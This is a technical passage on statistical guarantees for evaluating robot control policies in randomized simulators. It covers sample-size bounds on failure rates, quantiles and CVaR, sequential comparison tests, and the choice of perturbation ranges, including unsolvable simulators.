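An engineer who tests a policy in 299 independently sampled simulators can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all simulators would give a return below the lowest one in the test. That lowest return can exceed all the returns from the worst 1% of simulators only if the test includes none of them. With $n$ simulators, the probability of this is $0.99^n$, which is just under 5% when $n = 299$.

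The rule limits the fraction of simulators that would score below the worst one drawn, but not how far below it they would score. In the satellite study by Roos and colleagues, 100,000 random draws imply that at most about 0.003% of satellites are worse than the worst one drawn. Yet a worst-case search found a satellite whose peak amplification was 2.6 times that of the worst one drawn.

Chen and Zhou (2008) proved in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* that the count can't be reduced if the returns have a continuous distribution. When many returns are equal, as with robots that either finish or fall, the guarantee still holds and may be stronger than stated. They also calculated that a test needs 1,483 samples to give 99.5% confidence that at least 99.5% of results lie between the lowest and highest sampled values. Bounding only the lower end takes 1,058.

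A guarantee about the lowest return is also a guarantee about a quantile, since the statement that at most 1% of simulators score below some value makes that value a lower bound on the 1st percentile. Larger samples allow a less pessimistic choice. With 100 simulators, the fifth-lowest return is a 95% lower bound on the 10th percentile, and with 1,000 it is the 85th-lowest. In general, the engineer takes the $j$-th lowest return, where $j$ is the largest number that satisfies

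$$\Pr(\text{fewer than } j \text{ of } n \text{ simulators fall in the worst share } \alpha) \le \delta$$

### Bounds on the mean and CVaR

Vincent and colleagues also give bounds for the mean and for CVaR. All four of their bounds assume rollouts are independent draws from the same distribution, so they do not apply to a fixed grid. They also assume that the simulator, with its random parameters, matches the real system exactly, and the bounds weaken when it doesn't. They assume nothing about the robot's complexity or the shape of the return distribution.

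The mean and CVaR need one more assumption, a known limit $G_{\min}$ below which no return can fall. Stated for returns, the lower bound on CVaR is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\,h\,G_{\min} + \int_0^{\alpha-h}\hat q_u\,du\right] \quad\text{with}\quad h=\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\delta}{2n}}$$

where $\hat q_u$ is the sampled quantile at level $u$. In words, take the worst share $\alpha$ of the sampled returns, remove the best part of it, of size $h$, and put the worst possible return in its place. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the bound on the mean.

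To see how the four bounds differ, suppose policy A from the toy example returns 0 in 50 of 1,000 simulators and 100 in the rest. The last two columns give the 95% bounds for two values of the worst possible return.

| Measure | Observed | Bound if the worst possible return is 0 | Bound if it is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 10th percentile | 100 | 100 | 100 |
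| Mean | 95 | 91.1 | 52.4 |
| CVaR at 10% | 50 | 11.3 | −376 |

No rollout scored −1,000, but the possibility of such a score lowers the bound on the mean by almost 39 points. If there were no limit on how low a return could be, the mean could not be bounded from below at all. Suppose one simulator in 10,000 returns −10 million. It lowers the true mean by about 1,000, yet a test of 1,000 random simulators would miss it 90% of the time. For a test of any size, a failure could be rare enough for the test to miss and severe enough to ruin the mean. Such a failure would hardly move the 10th percentile, so the bound on that percentile needs no limit on returns.

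Many simulated tasks have bounded returns because a rollout has a fixed number of steps and the reward per step is bounded. For other tasks, engineers can clip the reward, as Vincent and colleagues did for some of their robots. The guarantee then covers the clipped return, so if the clipped reward doesn't reflect how bad it is to wreck a robot, the bound doesn't either.

CVaR also takes many more simulators. The bound says nothing beyond $G_{\min}$ unless $h$ is smaller than $\alpha$, which requires

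$$n \ge \frac{-\ln\delta}{2\alpha^2}$$

These are the smallest usable tests at 95% confidence:

| Worst share of results | Quantile bound | CVaR bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |

Even with 600 simulators, the CVaR bound at 5% is barely above the worst possible return. Reducing the error $h$ to a tenth of the 5% share takes about 60,000 simulators. The number is this high partly because the method allows the same error at every point of the distribution, although a test can estimate a share near zero more precisely than one near a half. The earlier, much lower estimates of how many extra simulators CVaR needs assumed normally distributed returns.

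In simulated trials, Vincent and colleagues computed each bound 1,000 times from fresh batches of 100 rollouts, using three kinds of robot. The robots started in random positions, and the physical constants stayed the same. All four bounds held at least 80% of the time, as guaranteed. The quantile and failure-probability bounds were quite tight, while those for the mean and CVaR were somewhat loose.

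### A band around the whole distribution

The quantity $h$ comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers the entire return distribution at once. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$F(x) \le \hat F(x) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\delta}{2n}} \quad\text{for every } x$$

At 95% confidence, the margin of error on the share of returns below a given score is about 0.12 with 100 simulators, 0.039 with 1,000 and 0.012 with 10,000. For example, if 5% of 1,000 sampled returns are below that score, the true share is at most 8.9% at the same confidence.

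An owner can choose the failure threshold after looking at the plot, because the band's guarantee holds for all thresholds together. The bound on the failure probability is valid only if the team defined failure beforehand, but it is much tighter when failures are rare. If none of 1,000 returns falls below the threshold, the band allows a true failure rate of up to 3.9%, while the bound allows only 0.3%. A team that already knows what counts as a failure should therefore compute both.

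Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues replace the inequality with an exact formula from 1951, which gives the smallest margin that works for every continuous distribution. This helps most in small tests, shrinking the margin from 0.387 to 0.369 with ten rollouts but only from 0.122 to 0.121 with 100. The inequality is good enough for a simulated test with hundreds of rollouts.

For success rates, they use a bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This removes the slack caused by counting in whole numbers. The drawback is that two teams with identical results can report slightly different bounds.

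They tested both bounds on five simulated robot-arm tasks after changing the colors of objects or surroundings. For each task, they split 4,000 rollouts into 100 batches of 40, computed the bounds from each batch and compared them with the results of 1,000 separate rollouts. The target was for the bounds to hold in 95% of batches. Depending on the task, the bounds on the whole distribution held in 91% to 97% of batches, and the bounds on the success rate held in 90% to 97%. Chance can explain the shortfalls, since each task had only 100 batches. The uncorrected distributions were too optimistic about half the time.

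In a hardware test, a policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with no other red object. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%, so the second result would satisfy a user who requires 60%. Fifty rollouts can be enough to check a requirement like that, but they are far too few to show that failures are rare.

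### Ten parameters and ten billion runs

None of these formulas contains the number of uncertain parameters. That seems to contradict a calculation in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, an early paper by Stengel and Ryan on testing controllers with random parameters. They pointed out that matching a grid of ten values for each of ten parameters takes over ten billion runs. By the same reasoning, 10,000 runs are equivalent to fewer than three values per parameter, since $10{,}000^{1/10} \approx 2.5$.

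Both calculations are right, but the two tests measure different things. A grid shows what happens in every region of the parameter space, and the number of regions multiplies with each new parameter. A random test estimates the probability that the policy fails in a randomly drawn simulator. Each draw is either a failure or not, whether the simulator has two uncertain parameters or 200, so adding parameters does not by itself increase the number of draws needed. Similarly, a random poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

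Stengel and Ryan had earlier left open how to attach confidence levels to small samples. Their 1990 paper, *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems*, does so with binomial confidence intervals. Its example is a flexible robot arm with 14 uncertain parameters, for which a grid with ten values per parameter would have needed 100 trillion runs. In 50,000 random evaluations, the arm missed a requirement on its speed and damping with an estimated probability of 1.47%, with a 95% interval from 1.36% to 1.58%. A second requirement, on the path of the arm's tip, needed a slower simulation, so they ran it only 500 times. The estimated probability of missing that requirement was 18.4%, with an interval from 15.1% to 22.1%.

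The number of parameters still matters for diagnosing failures. A thousand random simulators may give an accurate estimate of the failure probability but too few failures to show which combination of parameters causes them.

### More simulators or more rollouts in each

With a budget of 1,000 rollouts, an engineer can visit 1,000 simulators once or 100 simulators ten times. For $M$ simulators with $K$ rollouts in each, the variance of the estimated mean return is

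$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{MK}$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between simulators and $\sigma_W^2$ the variance among rollouts within one. If the total $MK$ is fixed, the second term is the same however the engineer divides it. The first term is smallest when $M$ is as large as possible, so one rollout per simulator is best. The loss from choosing 100 simulators with ten rollouts each depends on how much of the variance lies between simulators.

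| Share of variance between simulators | Number of single-rollout simulators that would be as precise |
|---|---|
| 5% | 690 |
| 25% | 308 |
| 75% | 129 |

This share has to be measured because it can differ greatly even between similar methods. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) measured a similar share, with different tasks in place of perturbed simulators. About 75% of the variance in test scores on continuous tasks lay between tasks for one group of learning methods, compared with 24% to 45% for another group.

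Counting repeated rollouts as independent can also make a failure bound invalid. Suppose a policy completes ten rollouts in each of 100 simulators without failing. If failure depends entirely on the simulator, the nine repeats in each add no information, and the test rules out only failure probabilities above about 3%. Treating all 1,000 rollouts as independent would wrongly lower that bound to 0.3%.

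More than one rollout per simulator does pay in some cases. If setting up a simulator costs as much as $c$ rollouts, the best number of rollouts in each is about

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

With $c=20$ and equal variances, that is four or five. Drawing a new mass and friction usually takes almost no effort, but building a new scene or reloading a physical robot may take a lot.

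Separating the two kinds of spread also requires repeated rollouts in the same simulator. Two rollouts per simulator would be enough to distinguish the earlier hopper that fails in particular simulators from the one that fails by chance, because the first would get the same result both times. An engineer could run these repeats in only some of the simulators.

Finally, the term $\sigma_B^2/M$ disappears when the test set already contains every case of interest, so only repeats can reduce the remaining noise. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate robots, has 42 fixed tasks and resource-intensive episodes. It runs the 23 tasks with the most variable scores four times and the other 19 once. These 111 episodes give a less variable overall score than running every task three times, which takes 126. Repeating the most variable cases more often would work equally well for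 a fixed list of simulators.

*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) shows that scores on a fixed set of task variants can be noisy without enough repeats. It collected 50 rollouts for each of 54 variants and then drew smaller samples from them. With six rollouts per variant, 324 in all, the middle 95% of overall scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51, so two research groups evaluating the same model this way could report scores several points apart.

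### Comparing policies in the same simulators

A team that wants to know which of two policies is better can run both in the same simulators and compare them one simulator at a time. Hard simulators usually lower both returns, and the shared part cancels in the difference. If two policies' returns have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$, the variance of the difference between their means over $n$ shared simulators is

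$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}$$

If two policies' returns have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, pairing reduces the number of simulators needed by a factor of five. Pairing doesn't help when comparing A with B, because B returns 93 in every simulator and so its returns don't vary with A's.

Pairing can also make a small change in the failure rate easier to detect. Suppose an old policy fails in 50 of 1,000 simulators. A new one succeeds in 15 of those 50 but fails in four others, for a total of 39 failures. If the policies had been tested in separate sets of simulators, 50 failures against 39 would be weak evidence that the new one is better, since equally good policies would differ by at least that much in its favor about 12% of the time. In shared simulators, only the 19 cases where the policies disagree matter. If the policies were equally good,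 the new one would win at least 15 of those 19 only 1% of the time.

### Choosing the best of several policies

Vincent and colleagues use an example of 100 identical policies to show the danger of picking a winner. They test each policy separately and pick the one with the best bound. Because the policies are equally good, the winner is the one that happened to get the most favorable simulators, and its bound is probably too optimistic. If each of $m$ bounds holds with probability $1-\delta$, the bound for the selected policy may hold with a probability as low as $(1-\delta)^m$. For 20 policies and 95% bounds, that is 36%.

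To correct for this, they compute each bound with a smaller error rate:

$$\bar\delta = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$$

If all the policies share the same simulators, their results are not independent, and the team should use the slightly stricter $\delta/m$. The required number of simulators depends on the error rate only through its logarithm, so correcting for 20 policies only roughly doubles it. Excluding a 1% failure probability takes 299 simulators for one policy and 597 shared simulators for the best of 20.

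Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain density and friction. They ran each of 20 fixed movement sequences 30 times, picked the one with the best bound on a cost quantile, and repeated the whole experiment 500 times. The corrected bound held at least 80% of the time, as intended, but the uncorrected bound did not.

A team can avoid the correction for comparing several policies by choosing a policy on one set of simulators and testing it on another. This is usually the better plan when simulators are easy to draw, because the final test then involves only one policy, chosen beforehand.

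Ranking all the policies takes more comparisons than finding a good one. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, and dividing a 5% error rate equally among them leaves 0.026% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reassigns the decided pairs' share of the error rate to the undecided pairs, and uses the results so far to choose which policy to run next. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee. It can also use simulated results to choose which pairs to concentrate on, and a poor simulator makes the ranking slower but not less reliable.

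### Stopping early

Stopping when the results look good breaks the guarantee of an ordinary test. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 1% of simulators. A team runs 299 simulators and accepts the policy if it never fails. If it fails exactly once, the team runs 174 more and applies the test that allows one failure in 473. Either test alone would accept this policy at most 5% of the time, but the combination accepts it 7.6% of the time. More chances to stop would raise that rate further.

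Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for comparing two success rates. The engineer sets a maximum number of trials and a limit on the probability of a false result. STEP spreads that probability over the trials and calculates in advance which scores justify stopping after each one. In their experiments it stopped as follows:

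| Task | Success rates of the two policies | Error limit | Trials available per policy | Trials used per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel (real robot) | 56%, 92% | 5% | 50 | 19 |
| Spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8%, 39% | 1% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40%, 56% | 1% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0%, 3% | 1% | 500 | 225 |
| Carrot on a plate (real robot) | 68%, 76% | 5% | 100 | no decision |

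The last row shows why a few dozen trials may be too few to compare robots. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate that if the true success rates were 68% and 76%, a confident decision would require allowing up to about 500 trials per policy, roughly ten times the usual number.

For returns that are not simply success or failure, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues use a running total of evidence. It starts at 1, and each pair of rollouts multiplies it by

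$$1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the returns of the new and old policies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number that the procedure sets before each pair. It works like a series of bets on the new policy. If that policy is no better on average, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most one in 20. The engineer can therefore stop as soon as the total reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with an error rate of at most 5%. The argument depends only on the average difference within a pair, so both policies can run in the same simulator.

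On the hopper, this procedure separated policies from two learning algorithms after 12 rollouts each. It needed 267 on a pendulum task, where two other policies performed similarly and their returns varied widely. But 12 rollouts provide almost no information about the lower tail of the returns, and could easily miss a failure that happens in 5% of simulators.

### A plan for 1,000 rollouts

Suppose a team has two candidate hopper policies, a budget of 1,000 rollouts, and a simulator in which drawing a new mass and friction takes negligible compute. The team writes down the perturbation distribution, the definition of a failure, the confidence level and the number of rollouts before running any of them.

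The team spends the first 200 rollouts choosing a policy, running both candidates once in the same 100 simulators. If one fails in eight simulators where the other succeeds, and the reverse happens in one, the choice is fairly clear. If the results are close, the team can look at the mean or the lowest returns. A wrong choice doesn't invalidate the final test, because at worst the team gets a valid assessment of the weaker policy.

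It then runs the chosen policy once in each of 800 new simulators. At 95% confidence, the results support these statements:

| Result in 800 simulators | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|
| No failures | Failure probability below 0.37% |
| 3 failures | Failure probability below 0.97% |
| 8 failures | Failure probability below 1.8% |
| The 30th-lowest return | The 5th percentile is at least this high |
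| The 66th-lowest return | The 10th percentile is at least this high |
| The plotted distribution | The true share below any score is at most 4.3 percentage points higher |

Each statement holds with 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident that two of them are both true, the team can compute each at 97.5%, which raises the limit after a clean test from 0.37% to 0.46%. For CVaR at 10%, a guaranteed bound would replace almost half of the worst tenth of returns with the worst possible return. The average of the 80 lowest returns, labeled as an estimate, is more informative.

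If the team had used 80 simulators with ten rollouts each, a test with no failures might have excluded only failure probabilities above 3.7%. If its customer requires a failure probability below 0.1%, 1,000 random rollouts are too few however the team divides them among simulators, because even a test with no failures needs 2,995. The team should check this before it starts, while it can still ask for a larger budget or plan a guided test with importance weights.

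## Which perturbations to test, and how wide

Every conclusion from such a test depends on the perturbation distribution the team chose at the start. Stengel and Ryan give an example in which changing the perturbation range reverses the ranking of two controllers. Both controllers stabilize the same unstable system, and the only uncertain parameter is how strongly a command acts on that system, with a design value of 1. One controller has a low gain, so it responds mildly to errors, and the other has a high gain.

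For each controller, Stengel and Ryan calculated an interval that the parameter has to stay in for the system to be stable, though staying in it doesn't quite guarantee stability. The interval runs from 0.875 to 1.0625 for the low gain and from 0.9902 to 1.0001 for the high gain. They tested the controllers on 3,500 random draws of the parameter. Their uniform distributions stayed inside the interval, but their normal distributions had a standard deviation of half its width, so some draws fell outside.

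| How the parameter varies | Low gain: unstable | High gain: unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, scaled to each controller's own interval | 48% | 33% |
| Uniform over each controller's own interval | 27% | 1% |
| Normal, with the low-gain controller's spread for both | 48% | 96% |

The high-gain controller looks better in the upper two rows only because its test covers a range about 19 times narrower. Installing a more sensitive controller does not reduce uncertainty about the machine, so the bottom row is the fair comparison for two controllers that would run the same machine.

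### Measured tolerances and the uniform distribution

The best test ranges come from the physical machine. Stengel and Ryan expect most uncertain parameters to have firm limits, because quality control removes out-of-tolerance parts and because size and weight have physical bounds. A manufacturer that rejects torsos more than 3% off their specified mass can test exactly that range. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, notes that a simulator's settings need calibration against the physical robot if its scores are to substitute for real-world scores.

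Tolerances give a parameter's limits but not the probabilities of the values between them, and engineers often treat every value in the range as equally likely. Bai, Tempo and Fu gave a mathematical defense of this habit in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*. They first warn that the failure probability over the same range can vary from 0, if the distribution avoids all the failing parameter values, to 1, if it covers only those values. A failure probability therefore means little without a reason for choosing the distribution.

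Uniform sampling can be defended as a way to search for the worst case. Suppose an engineer knows only that a small change in the simulator's parameters changes performance by at most $L$ times the size of that change, and wants enough random draws for the worst sampled result to be close to the true worst. Any nonuniform distribution makes some region less likely to be sampled than the uniform distribution does, and the worst case could be in that region. A guarantee that covers every such performance function therefore requires the fewest draws when the distribution is uniform.

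The argument holds only if the parameter range is bounded and performance changes gradually across it. A hopper that walks at one friction value and falls at a slightly lower one meets the second condition only with an enormous $L$. The number of draws required also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The result concerns where to look for poor performance, not how likely each parameter value is in a real machine.

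Bai and colleagues also cite a theorem by Barmish and Lagoa that makes the uniform distribution the cautious choice when the set of passing parameter values is convex and symmetric about the center. Under those conditions, it gives the lowest chance of passing among a class of symmetric distributions with independent parameters. Bai and colleagues point out that the conditions generally don't hold.

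Their numerical example shows another weakness of using the failing share of the range to measure risk. A system has four uncertain parameters, and the largest centered box containing only stable systems extends at most 0.01 in each direction. They drew 4,603 systems from a box 50 times wider and found every one stable, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the wider box is unstable. Yet they know that systems in the wider box whose first parameter is exactly 0.01 are not stable. These systems form a slice with no thickness, which random draws practically never hit. If the real machine's first parameter is very close to 0.01, the machine is barely stable, even though the failing share is small.

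### Plotting the pass rate against the range

Engineers who cannot defend any single range can report results for many. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2004), in *Fast Construction of Robustness Degradation Function*, describe a curve that gives the share of systems that pass as the range widens:

$$P(r) = \frac{\text{volume of the passing part of } B(r)}{\text{volume of } B(r)}$$

Here $B(r)$ contains every parameter list within distance $r$ of the nominal one. Stengel and Ryan's equations are simple enough to work out this curve for their two controllers, with $r$ as the largest change from the design value:

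| Largest change $r$ | Low gain: stable | High gain: stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 49% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 69% | 5% |
| 50% | 14% | 1% |

Both controllers always pass with changes of up to 0.01%, so the test cannot separate them, and both usually fail with changes of up to 50%. The test is most informative around 5%, where the pass rates differ by 90 percentage points. The low-gain controller does at least as well at every range, so it lost the original comparison only because each controller was tested over a different range.

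Drawing the curve can take many simulations. In an example with three uncertain parameters, Chen and colleagues wanted 26,492 draws at each of 100 ranges, or about 2.6 million in all. They started with the widest range and reused the result of any uniform draw that also fell inside a narrower one, since such a draw is also uniform over the narrower range. This cut the number of simulations by a factor of 41, to about 65,000.

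Readers can use the same trick to choose their own range if the tester saved each simulator's parameters. They keep the draws that fall inside their range and discard the rest. This wastes a lot of draws when there are many parameters. Halving the range of each of ten parameters leaves only one uniform draw in 1,024. The other draws each have at least one parameter in the outer half of its range, so the test contains almost no simulators close to the nominal one.

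The curve still requires one judgment about how to scale the different parameters that $r$ combines. In the example of Chen and colleagues, $r = 1$ allows a 10% change in one parameter but only a 5% change in the other two, and a different scaling would produce a different curve.

Benchmark designers often deliberately choose perturbations that are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish policies. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) uses disturbances ranging from levels at which most policies succeeded to levels at which all of them failed. A range that is too easy soon stops being useful, and *RoboLab* attributes the rapid saturation of robot benchmarks to training and testing in the same simulated environments. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*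 (2025), a study of methods for choosing training environments, finds that scores on a maze test with 60 walls are less saturated than on its other tests, leaving the most room for improvement.

A perturbation range chosen to reveal differences between methods is useful for research, but the resulting failure rate does not measure how reliable an owner's robots are. If the designer widens the range until half the policies fail, those robots do not become any less reliable.

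### Testing inside and outside the training range

Packer and colleagues built their 2018 benchmark around the difference between familiar and unfamiliar simulators. Each of its six tasks has three versions. The default version has fixed parameters. The random version draws every parameter uniformly from an interval around its default, and the extreme version draws every parameter from outside that interval. These are the values for the hopper:

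| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

They trained policies on each version and tested them on each version. "Interpolation" is the success rate of policies trained and tested on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the success rates for three pairings: trained on default and tested on random, trained on default and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme. A2C, like PPO, is an ordinary learning algorithm. The results are for simple networks without memory.

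| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, six tasks | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO, six tasks | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO, six tasks | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| PPO, hopper only | 86% | 40% | 10% |

In the default simulator, A2C and PPO perform equally well. Outside the training range, A2C leads by about 15 percentage points, which tests at the default values could not have shown. These figures are averages over six tasks, and scores vary widely between tasks. A2C scored 94% for extrapolation on the cart-and-pole task, so the extreme version of that task is nearly too easy, while PPO scored 10% on the hopper, which is close to the minimum.

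Part of the decline from left to right is expected, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a default-trained policy would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The comparisons between methods are more informative, as is the finding that ordinary training on random simulators often works well within the same range.

The extreme version also leaves a gap, because all its parameters are out of range at once. A hopper with very low friction but normal power and density belongs to neither version. If the outer limits of the three hopper parameters define a box, the random version covers 11% of it and the extreme version 14%, leaving 75% uncovered. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), a study of how to predict robot-arm performance from recorded data, avoids this gap when testing unfamiliar object positions by drawing them from an outer box and rejecting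 those inside an inner one. This keeps the cases where only one coordinate is unusual.

In later work, researchers still distinguish familiar from unfamiliar simulators, as in the tests of the two-legged walker. They have also tried letting the learning algorithm find a suitable training range itself, and found that no policy could handle some of the test simulators.

### Simulators that no policy can solve

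In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) deliberately used ranges that include impossible robots. Their hopper's torso size varied from −0.1 to 0.2, so a third of the range was negative. Their algorithm shifted training towards simulators where the policy earned high returns and settled on sizes between 0.0015 and 0.09, about 30% of the range. If those were the only solvable sizes, even a perfect policy would fail in about 70% of uniformly drawn simulators. The 10th percentile, CVaR at 10% and the minimum would then be calculated only from robots that cannot hop under any policy.

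Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, give an example where the limit of solvability has a formula. A cart has to balance at the center of a frictionless slope whose angle $\omega$ may be anything up to 90 degrees either way. If its motor can push with at most force $a_{\max}$ and its weight is $F_g$, it can hold its position only when

$$|\omega| \le \arcsin\frac{a_{\max}}{F_g}$$

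A motor that can push with a force of half the cart's weight can handle slopes of up to 30 degrees, a third of the range. Tiboni and colleagues point out that very bad returns from unsolvable simulators lower the mean but not the median. That holds only while such simulators are a minority. Here two thirds of the slopes are unsolvable, so the median return also comes from an unsolvable slope.

Unsolvable cases can also make the wrong policy score higher on a test. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses a small platform surrounded by lava, with a hidden goal that may be on the platform or in the lava. Each step subtracts 1 point, stepping into lava subtracts 15 and ends the rollout, and a rollout lasts at most 20 steps. When the goal is in the lava, a policy that carefully searches the platform scores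 −20, while one that jumps straight into the lava scores about −15. The jumping policy therefore has the higher minimum over all goal positions. It also has the higher average, because most of the positions are in the lava. In training, both the worst-case objective and plain randomization produced policies that jump.

Lanier and colleagues call a simulator $p$ feasible if some policy can reach a chosen return $\lambda$ in it:

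$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[G \mid p, \pi] \ge \lambda$$

Checking this usually means training a reference policy for each simulator. Lanier and colleagues used three simulated robots, including the hopper. For each robot, they laid an 11-by-11 grid over two parameters and trained seven policies at every point, for a total of 847 training runs. Mozifian and colleagues also trained a separate policy at each point of a hopper grid, which took 4 billion simulation steps, compared with 12 million for the single policy they were testing.

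Reference policies can also be misleading. If training goes badly, a solvable simulator looks unsolvable. Tiboni and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a box while 17 parameters varied over wide ranges. Policies trained on the full ranges from the start succeeded in 0.02% of simulated test rollouts. Policies trained with their own method, which gradually widens the ranges during training, succeeded in 67% of rollouts over the same ranges. Someone who had tried only the first approach might have concluded that the task was unsolvable. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a reference policy trained in one simulator can specialize in it. Two simulators can each be solvable even if no single policy can solve both without knowing which one it is in.

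Once the reference returns exist, a tester can report regret, which is the best achievable return minus the return of the tested policy. Unsolvable simulators then stop dominating the results, because no policy could have done much better in them. But regret measures room for improvement, and the simulator with the most room need not be the one where the policy does worst. In this invented example, a hopper that scores below 2,500 has fallen:

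| Simulator | Best achievable return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal torso | 3,500 | 2,600 | 900 |
| Heavy torso | 2,600 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Impossible torso | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Regret is highest with the normal torso, where the policy is merely slow. An owner would care more about the heavy torso, where the robot falls but a better policy would keep it upright.

Excluding unsolvable simulators leaves the original returns unchanged. *No Regrets* (2024), a study of how to choose training environments, draws 10,000 random but solvable levels and runs the policy ten times on each. It then reruns the policy on the worst-scoring fraction of levels and reports the success rate from the new runs. Reusing the first runs would make the policy look worse than it is, because some levels score badly only by chance. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark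 for four-legged robots, measures this bias with 2,000 simulated levels that all have a true success rate of 50%. After four rollouts on each, about 6% of the levels have no successes and another 25% have one, so the worst quarter seems to have a success rate of 19%. Choosing the levels with one set of rollouts and scoring them with another gives 49%.

A path-finding algorithm can determine whether a maze is solvable, but physical tasks rarely allow such a check. The four-legged benchmark counts a level as solvable if at least one training run of any tested method succeeds on it at least once. This requires no extra rollouts, but it makes the test set depend on which methods are tested. If a new method solves a level that no other method has solved, every other method gains a failure. The score also leaves out levels that no current method solves, although some of them may be solvable and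 important.

Testers should be especially wary of using the policy's own failures to narrow the range. Mozifian and colleagues warn that judging solvability by the current policy's performance could make training concentrate on a few easy simulators, and they added a penalty to prevent this. Their learned ranges also depended on the training method, with the upper limit for torso size rising from about 0.09 to 0.14 when they trained on the worst tenth of rollouts, as EPOpt does. A simulator can also be solvable but physically impossible. Their learned range for the hopper's friction still included negative values, running from −3 to 3.

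The report should count excluded simulators separately. Suppose policy A fails in five of 100 simulators, and in three of those five, every reference policy fails too. A developer can work on the other two failures, out of 97 solvable simulators. An owner whose robots may meet all 100 conditions still has a 5% failure rate, and needs to know that better training would fix less than half of those failures.

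### Grids, random draws and single-parameter sweeps

Many papers vary one parameter while leaving the others at their defaults, as Pinto and colleagues did for torso mass and friction. They also varied the two together, which can reveal failures that neither single-parameter curve shows. Suppose a hopper falls whenever its extra mass and its loss of friction, in percent, add up to more than 60, and a tester changes each by up to 50% either way:

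| Test | Simulators | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time, 11 values each | 21 | 0 |
| 11-by-11 grid | 121 | 10 |
| Uniform random draws | 121 | about 10 |

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) plotted separate curves for mass and friction on four simulated robots. They then tested 121 combinations per robot because they considered changing one parameter too simple a model of a real task. Each square in their heat maps averages 160 rollouts from four saved policies in each of five training runs, so the maps describe the training method better than they describe any one policy.

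Researchers can summarize the same grid in very different ways. Chen and colleagues took the minimum at each distance from the center in the cart-and-pole study. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) shows a heat map of mass and friction and also plots the distribution of rewards over the test simulators, so it is one of the few papers to report both where a policy does badly and how often.

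A grid over 17 uncertain parameters, as with the box-pushing arm, would be far too large, so random draws are the only one of these designs that can include combinations of all the parameters. Random draws are poor at showing the exact friction at which a robot starts to slip. A few sweeps through the parameters that matter most can add that detail, but a set of sweeps without failures is not evidence that combinations are safe.

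### Parameters that vary together

Drawing each parameter separately assumes that the parameters are independent, but in a physical robot they often aren't. *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (2020) changes a robot's mass to between 50% and 200% of its original value, either for the whole body at once or link by link. If a robot has four equally heavy links and the factors are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, a single factor for the whole body makes 25% of the robots more than a quarter overweight. Independent factors for each link make only 4% that heavy, because heavy and light links tend to cancel out. But independent factors also produce lopsided robots, which a single factor never does. A single factor therefore suits tests of heavier material throughout the body, while separate factors suit tests of unevenly placed cargo.

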